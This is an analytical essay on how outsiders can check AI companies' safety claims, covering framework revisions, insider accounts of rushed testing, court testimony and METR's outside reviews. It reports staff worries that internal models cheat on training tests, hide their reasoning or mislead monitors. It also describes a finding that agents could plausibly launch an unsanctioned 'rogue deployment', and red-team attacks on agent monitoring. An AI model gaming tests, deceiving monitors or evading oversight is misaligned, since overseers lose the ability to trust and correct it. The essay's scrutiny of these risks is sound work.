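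Anthropic explained the 2026 change at length. It said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable, and would set out separately what the whole industry needed to do. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

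If Karnofsky is right that a strict rule pressures staff to find a model safe, readers should give less weight to any finding in Anthropic's earlier cards that let the company avoid a pause. Anthropic did conclude that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, but it had those safeguards ready, so the conclusion did not stop the release.

Critics saw the rewrite as a failure they had predicted. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher quotes them and adds that Anthropic now has two sets of rules, since it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels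 of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards, but notes that the more detailed policy has no legal force.

If outsiders were citing competition in 2024 as the reason the pledge would fail, it can't have been a new discovery in 2026. This somewhat weakens the idea that Anthropic revised the policy only because it had learned something. On the other hand, Anthropic damaged its reputation by announcing the change, when it could have kept the pledge and interpreted it loosely. Its explanation is probably sincere, but a company that found the rule too burdensome would likely give the same one.

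Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were still writing *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* when version 3.0 came out, and they cite Anthropic's public reasoning as proof that companies can explain their revisions. Zhu, however, counted 86 material changes, of which Anthropic's explanation of some 14,000 words fully announced only 28 and left 27 unmentioned. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic explained the largest change thoroughly and passed over many smaller ones. It published no redline for this revision, though it has done so for five others.

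The new wording also makes Anthropic's stated reasons harder to check. Under the old text, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had met a security standard before it continued training. Now the duty to delay depends on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't observe that belief. If Anthropic releases a model without delay, it can say it was not far enough ahead for the duty to apply.

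### The case for changing the rules

Companies have good reasons to revise these documents. They wrote the first versions before the models existed, so some of their guesses about dangerous capabilities were bound to be wrong. When OpenAI announced its rewrite, it said much of its framework dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to fix the best standards, so the looseness of SB 53 may be a strength. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might also tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

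A safety framework can serve two purposes. It can help a company learn how to manage risks, and for that purpose frequent revision is healthy, while rigid promises can do harm by creating the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. It can also let outsiders hold the company to its promises, and then outsiders lose something each time a promise is loosened. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they concluded that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

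Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, OpenAI could have complied with version 2 in many different ways, and readers could learn little about what it did from a statement that it complied.

When a company revises its safety rules just as they begin to restrict it, it is hard to tell whether the company has learned something or finds the old rules inconvenient. OpenAI started rewriting its framework as its models were reaching the Critical threshold. A company would notice a badly drafted threshold at that point, but that is also when the threshold would start to cost it money.

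This defence justifies changing the rules, but not leaving changes out of the explanation. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it published a redline that marked all five material changes, but its two written summaries missed two of them. A redline, however, marks trivial edits the same way as important ones. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction. The list for version 3.0 would have 86 items, and most readers would skip it, but anyone checking a particular claim could find the relevant line.

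### Checking a card against the right text

To test a claim that a release followed the framework, a reader should first find the version in force on the release date. Anthropic published five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version labels don't always identify a single text, because Zhu's collection includes nine files that companies replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, but two that Meta had made to version 1.1 by late March 2025 were not. Meta removed words that extended its framework to models that matched the most advanced ones, as well as those that surpassed them. It also changed "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario" in the condition for not releasing a model. The Internet Archive and Zhu's published collection preserve many of these texts, and The Midas Project keeps a log of changes.

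The next step is to compare that version with the one before it, without relying on the company's summary. In its February 2025 framework, Google defined one danger level for AI research as a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In the September 2025 version, the phrase is "has been used", and the numerical example is gone. Read literally, the new definition means that a test of a model's capabilities would no longer show that it had reached the level. If Google reported that a model from spring 2025 and one from early 2026 were both below the level, the two statements would mean different things.

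It makes sense to read the card only after reading the framework, looking for places where the company explains what it takes a rule to mean. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI put its statement about activating safeguards in the introduction and its narrower reading of them in a note much further on. A reader with the framework open would know to look for the missing safeguard.

Sometimes the older text is no longer available. Anthropic has issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework and removed the first three from the website where it published them. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons on 8 June 2026. Readers can see that a model released in May faced a different threshold from one released in July, but they can't see what the earlier threshold was.

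## What insiders say about shortened testing and skipped reviews

System cards rarely record how long testing took or what managers said to one another before a launch. Current and former employees sometimes tell reporters or courts about both. They saw part of the process and did not write the company's explanation, so they can corroborate or contradict it in a way another company blog post can't.

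Insiders differ in how much they risk by speaking. An anonymous source who exaggerates will probably never be identified. A former executive who criticizes a company in public risks their reputation and sometimes money, and a witness who lies under oath commits a crime. People who risk more have more reason to be accurate, but they may still not know why a model came out when it did.

### Days of testing for o3

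On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said testers had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, and attributes the word "reckless" to a current tester. Other outlets, such as Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), relayed the Financial Times story without corroborating it.

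The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests need custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning, extra training that shows what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older and weaker models. A former technical employee also said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development.

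OpenAI's system card for o3-mini is consistent with the complaint about fine-tuning. In it, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model. The card was already public when the Financial Times published, though, so the sources or the reporters may have taken the point from it.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI credited automated tests for its efficiency gains. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published four days after the Financial Times report. The framework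 describes what OpenAI intends to do, so it doesn't show how long anyone had to test o3.

OpenAI published the o3 card on release day, but readers can't tell from the date whether testing took days or months. The time may have mattered especially for o3, because OpenAI judged the model to be "on the cusp" of the High threshold in biology. With a result that close, a few more weeks spent drawing out the model's best performance could change that judgment.

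The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent part of the six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it fixing problems it had found, which is not testing in the sense the o3 testers meant. The fall from months to days was also more gradual, since OpenAI had already squeezed at least one important set of tests into a week in 2024.

### One week for GPT-4o

That earlier case is the best documented of the anonymous accounts, because a company representative confirmed much of it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, doesn't name the three people who said this, because they feared retaliation. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and the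 testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the model, and one of the three complained that the company had planned it before knowing whether the model was safe.

A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that a week was enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do it and the team had told itself "Let's not do it again". These admissions embarrassed his employer, so they are better evidence than his assurance that the tests were sufficient. Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough.

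The representative also described how OpenAI had prepared. In April he raised the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and they agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs a few weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews such results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

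The fallback was a sensible precaution that spared managers a last-day choice between a late launch and a dangerous one. It also shows how limited the tests' influence was, since a bad result would have changed which version of GPT-4o came out but would not have stopped the launch. OpenAI's leaders must therefore have chosen the date for reasons other than the test results. None of the sources say what those reasons were, though the article as a whole suggests commercial pressure.

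OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after the launch. The card says that outside red teamers, people OpenAI recruits to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Someone who read only the card would picture months of testing, not the week the Post described. The two accounts can both be right, because the week was for the tests that OpenAI ran under its framework once it had the model. Some of the red teaming also took place after the May launch, so it could not have influenced it.

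OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had at first held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work. The three anonymous people did not address that delay in the article, so their account of a rushed week does not contradict her explanation for it. Held also said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times described testing periods of days.

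### How much automation explains

Some of the shortening is probably harmless. With enough computers, software can put a benchmark's questions to a model and grade the answers in an afternoon, while human graders would need weeks. If OpenAI automated its tests between GPT-4 and o3, it could have run more of them in less time.

Other kinds of test don't speed up this way. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, a company has to recruit people, give some of them the model and watch them work. The GPT-4o team needed evaluators on standby in different cities for similar reasons. Fine-tuning also takes time, because someone has to collect suitable data first. The Financial Times said OpenAI had run these tests only on weaker models, and automation is a poor explanation for not running them on stronger ones. It is also a poor explanation for giving the Safety Advisory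 Group less time, since a committee still needs time to review the results of faster tests.

If OpenAI is right that checkpoints barely differ from the final model, testing them would explain much of why the final testing period was so short. The team could do most of the work early and use the last few days to confirm the results. OpenAI could support this claim by running its automated tests on both versions and publishing the difference, which would take little time if the tests are as fast as it says.

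The eight sources also said that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, which would be surprising if the team had better tools. They may have been measuring resources in staff and weeks, which automation replaces. Or OpenAI may have automated the easy tests and dropped some of the hard ones, in which case its account and theirs would both be accurate.

### The warnings of November 2026

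On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models the companies had not released. According to Daily Sabah, employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

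The sources had two main technical concerns. The first was that the companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to cheat on the tests and get around its restrictions. The second was that the most advanced internal models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that keeping the systems under control had been difficult or at times impossible in some testing. It also notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and gave no response from executives to that particular charge.

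Both companies mostly agreed with their staff in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said a model is not safe just because the company keeps it in-house, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases "even when it costs us". Anthropic also told Axios that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

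The Axios report will make either company a little more believable if it later cites safety as the reason for a delay. Safety can be the real reason only if someone inside the company is worried, and a large number of people apparently were. But the replies are about what the companies could or might do, and neither company links the general worry to a decision about a particular model.

The word "unreleased" can also mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, including one it called Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work. If a model like that frightened an employee and was never released, the fear might have had nothing to do with the decision.

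### Former staff who spoke by name

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned a few days after the GPT-4o launch in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* attributes his resignation to a disagreement with the company's leaders over safety strategy.

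Leike had seen the company's priorities from a senior position, and he made his statement under his own name. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never got it, according to people familiar with its work. Leike's complaint was about research budgets and culture over a long period. He did not say that OpenAI had ignored a test result on GPT-4o, so any link between his post and that launch is the reader's inference. He also went to work for Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

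William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described in a podcast interview a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before GPT-4o came out, so he must have been talking about earlier products, which suggests that the squeezed week in May was part of a habit. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told the Financial Times that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were in a rush.

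### Who was free to speak

For some years, departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. When this became public in May 2024, Altman apologized and OpenAI dropped the terms.

In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks. In July, whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from taking concerns to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit process.

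Former employees' silence before these changes is almost no evidence of whether they thought OpenAI tested its models properly, and their silence since then is slightly better evidence. Fear of retaliation has outlasted OpenAI's exit terms, and it exists at other companies too. A former xAI engineer has sued the company, claiming it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Colleagues who see the case may decide to keep quiet, whether or not his claim succeeds.

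The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. People with a grievance are more likely to call a reporter, which makes the published accounts too negative. But people who hold a lot of equity or fear dismissal are less likely to call, which may hide some of the worst stories. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Murati's testimony

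In spring 2026, several former insiders gave evidence under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), a win could have hindered OpenAI's commercial plans. The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April.

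In a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Counsel asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said "No." Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that what he said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board.

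*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker had told the story before the trial and had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's sworn testimony adds some weight to that account, but it is not a second account. She did not describe the model as dangerous.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a harsher claim in front of the jury. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said in a question to an expert witness that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. If the New Yorker identified the right model, Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made the false statement. But by her account OpenAI did not skip the review, though it might have if she had not checked with Kwon. Her account is more reliable because she was directly involved, while Molo was asking the expert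 to assume facts he still had to prove.

This incident may be more useful for judging stated reasons than for judging how dangerous the model was. If Murati is right, the explanation given inside the company for skipping a safety review was false, and the chief technology officer could find this out only by asking the lawyer herself. An employee who later wrote a system card might have repeated the explanation in good faith. Altman may also have misunderstood Kwon, since the reported testimony establishes that the two accounts differed but does not explain why.

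Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", though Musk's side used the testimony to attack his honesty. She had wanted him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her, and she accused him of telling people opposite things and creating "chaos". Asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a courtroom reporter quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury*. She still wanted him to stay on as chief executive after the board fired him that November, and she pressed the board to justify its decision more fully.

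That makes a personal vendetta less likely and her account of the safety board easier to believe, but it also limits what the account proves. Someone worried mainly about safety would probably have described the episode as an attempt to avoid a safety check, whereas Murati treated it as an example of having to verify her chief executive's statements. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a reason to make OpenAI look bad, though she passed up some easy chances to do so.

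### GPT-4 in India, and the old board

Rosie Campbell worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, when she left after the company dissolved her team. She testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that this release was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in 2023.

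Campbell said that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI should set strong precedents and follow its safety process reliably as the technology grew more powerful. This was a concession from a witness for Musk's side, which makes her more credible about the facts. It also means that a review would probably not have stopped the release, so the episode is about whether OpenAI followed its procedures. Microsoft released the model, and Campbell's reported testimony does not show who at OpenAI knew.

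Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also conceded that building highly capable AI probably needed a great deal of funding and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison with xAI hurt Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but it has no bearing on what happened in India. Musk had somewhat weakened that claim himself a week earlier, when a lawyer asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. He replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

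Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that fired Altman, said the board had come to doubt whether the information he gave them was good enough to make decisions on, and that he had not told them about the launch of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former board member, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs corroboration, which McCauley provides on this point.

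Helen Toner's evidence more directly concerns a safety review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. It reports that Toner, then a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Committees usually record their approvals in writing, so outsiders could settle this claim if OpenAI or Microsoft published the record.

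In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which he had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether Murati's and Campbell's accounts of safety reviews are accurate, because jurors could have fully believed both and still found that OpenAI owed Musk nothing for its turn towards profit.

### How many separate witnesses

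There appear to be many accounts of Altman's conduct. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, described a pattern of dishonesty, as did a book, a magazine investigation and several newspapers. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes former board members' testimony about his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

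Many of these accounts go back to Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo to the board. Toner testified that he and Murati had provided the documentation behind Altman's firing, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence. When Toner said in 2024 that executives had given the board evidence of Altman lying, she was passing on their evidence, so her statement should not be counted as additional evidence. What she and McCauley saw for themselves, such as what Altman did or didn't tell the board about ChatGPT, is separate.

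Accounts of Murati's role also changed over time. After the New York Times named her and Sutskever as major sources for the board's decision, she strongly denied it, according to *OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Toner's testimony seems to contradict that denial, unless Murati gave the board documents without wanting or expecting it to fire Altman, which would fit her support for his return. Either way, her public statement at the time would have given outsiders a poor idea of her role, and they learned more once the participants had to testify under oath.

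The accounts of shortened testing are more independent of one another. Saunders left OpenAI before the GPT-4o launch, three people described that launch to the Post, and eight people described later models to the Financial Times. Some people may have spoken to both newspapers, which nobody outside the newsrooms can check. But OpenAI's preparedness representative confirmed the week of GPT-4o testing, which matters more than the exact number of critics.

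### What each insider could see

A tester knows how long the testing lasted, but may not know whether managers had already set a release date, or whether a committee met afterwards and what it discussed. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. If that is typical, staff could report in good faith that a step was skipped when another team had done it.

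People closer to a decision know more about it, but they usually have more of their own conduct to defend. Murati could say first-hand what Altman told her about the safety board, but she had also helped to agree the compressed plan for GPT-4o, so she would not be a neutral witness about that launch. Altman knows the most, and when the first question in his cross-examination was whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so."

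Insiders are more reliable on facts, such as how many days testers had, than on motives. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They may have heard this from a manager or inferred it from the news, as any outsider could, and the published summaries don't show which.

### Short tests and the decision to release

The length of testing doesn't show whether safety affected a release. If testers find a serious flaw on the second day and managers postpone the launch because of it, safety changed the release even though testing lasted less than a week. A long test makes no difference if managers have already decided to ignore the results. To show that safety did not decide a release, an insider would have to know what managers would have done with a bad result.

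The accounts contain little evidence about this. For GPT-4o, the fallback plan suggests that a bad result would have changed the model and not the release date. A senior executive insisted on a review of the model that Murati described after hearing that none was needed, so at least one person with authority took the process seriously. None of the accounts describes a test that found a serious danger in a model that OpenAI then released unchanged. Many of the staff who complained about the GPT-4o schedule had expected the model to pass. But hurried testers are less likely to find a danger, so the absence of such a case is only mildly reassuring.

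The accounts also concern launches that went ahead, while the disputed reasons are usually for delays and restrictions. Still, if OpenAI's managers have let launch dates cut into safety testing, outsiders should start out more doubtful when the company says it postponed a model for safety. But a company that usually hurries must have an important reason to wait, which could be a serious test result or a shortage of chips.

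An insider could help outsiders choose between these explanations by saying which problem came up first at the launch meeting. But people mostly leak to contradict a company, and an insider has little reason to call a reporter if the company's explanation is true, since the story would only repeat a press release. A lack of insider confirmation is therefore almost equally likely whether the stated reason is true or false, so outsiders should hardly count it against the company. If a delay ends and nobody has contradicted the official reason, outsiders should become slightly more confident in it, and more so if the company has many former employees who are free to talk.

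## What outside evaluators and regulators can check

Insiders usually describe a release after the fact, based on the part they saw. Outside evaluators can plan what evidence to request, and some can test the model themselves. What they learn depends on their access, so a reader of an outside review should first check how long it lasted, which model and documents the reviewers saw, and whether the company could block publication.

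### Testing a model from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. A few got models early, but usually only through an API, so they could send a model questions and read its answers but not see how the company had trained it. The terms were in confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence when evaluations happened, what they covered and what the evaluators published. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, as Google's did in 2025.

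The Berkeley nonprofit METR needs the developer's consent for most of this work. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR can also test a commercial model once it is on sale, but only the developer can give METR access before then.

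In September, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model. It had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, mostly to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR warned that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

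An evaluator with ten days of API access can check some claims about what a model can do. If a company said it held back a model because of its hacking ability, and the evaluator found that the model hacked no better than its predecessor, that would cast doubt on the explanation. Finding that the ability was real would support the explanation without proving it, since the company might have held the model back because it was waiting for chips. The evaluator would also need to know the planned launch date, which API access doesn't reveal.

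### Comparing the public and private versions

Reviewers need internal documents to judge a company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. When METR reviewed a pilot version in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, so it could also consider what Anthropic planned to cut. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

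In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism gives readers more reason to believe METR's favourable reviews.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, show how much the terms of outside review can vary. For one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The reviewers disclosed this and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions. The veto still weakens the review as evidence, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows to be published.

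For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

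This review also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold, while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

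Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. This made the situation sound more settled than Anthropic believed. It is a mild case of selective disclosure, and nobody could have found it by reading only the public report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under its agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's staff disagreed about some of the details.

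Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, and either would have been enough, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

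Reviewers with good access can still disagree about what a threshold means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the investigation. After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its official review, METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold.

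None of these reviews examined why Anthropic released a model on a particular date. But Anthropic's release decisions depend partly on whether its models are below the thresholds in its policy, so reviewers who doubt that a model was below a threshold also doubt part of the company's explanation for releasing it.

### Four companies in one report

On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

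This is useful because companies' voluntary promises to publish reports cover public releases, not models they keep for internal use. It is also more believable now that a developer might restrict an internal model for safety reasons. But the conclusion is about the four companies in general, so it doesn't show that any of them delayed a particular model for that reason.

METR has also tested safeguards directly, which can help check a company's claim that it is holding a model back until its monitoring improves. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that both tests found new vulnerabilities. These findings would support a claim by either company at the time that its monitoring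 needed work, but they don't show that the weaknesses were serious enough to delay a release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

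Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague. METR keeps the evaluators' work separate from that of its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and let the evaluators in voluntarily.

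Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In October that tier included SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological section of the August risk report. By the end of November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had widened access within six weeks, or the article applied METR's terms to all three. Readers should find out which tier an evaluator was in before treating its silence as approval.

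Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider is 51% confident in a company's claim that a safety finding caused a delay. An evaluator inside the company who is free to publish would publicly dispute a false explanation half the time and a true one 5% of the time. If the evaluator says nothing, the outsider's confidence should rise to about 66%. If the company blocks nine out of ten such disputes, the evaluator's silence should raise that confidence only to about 52%.

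Evaluators also need access to the relevant records. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on privileged information could matter most for release decisions. In the dispute that Mira Murati described under oath, she needed to know what OpenAI's legal department had said about a safety review. An evaluator at Anthropic who asked the same question might not get an answer, although staff could still say when a test result arrived and when managers changed the launch date.

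The independence of some evaluators is also in doubt. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a company for other contracts has a reason to overlook a misleading explanation.

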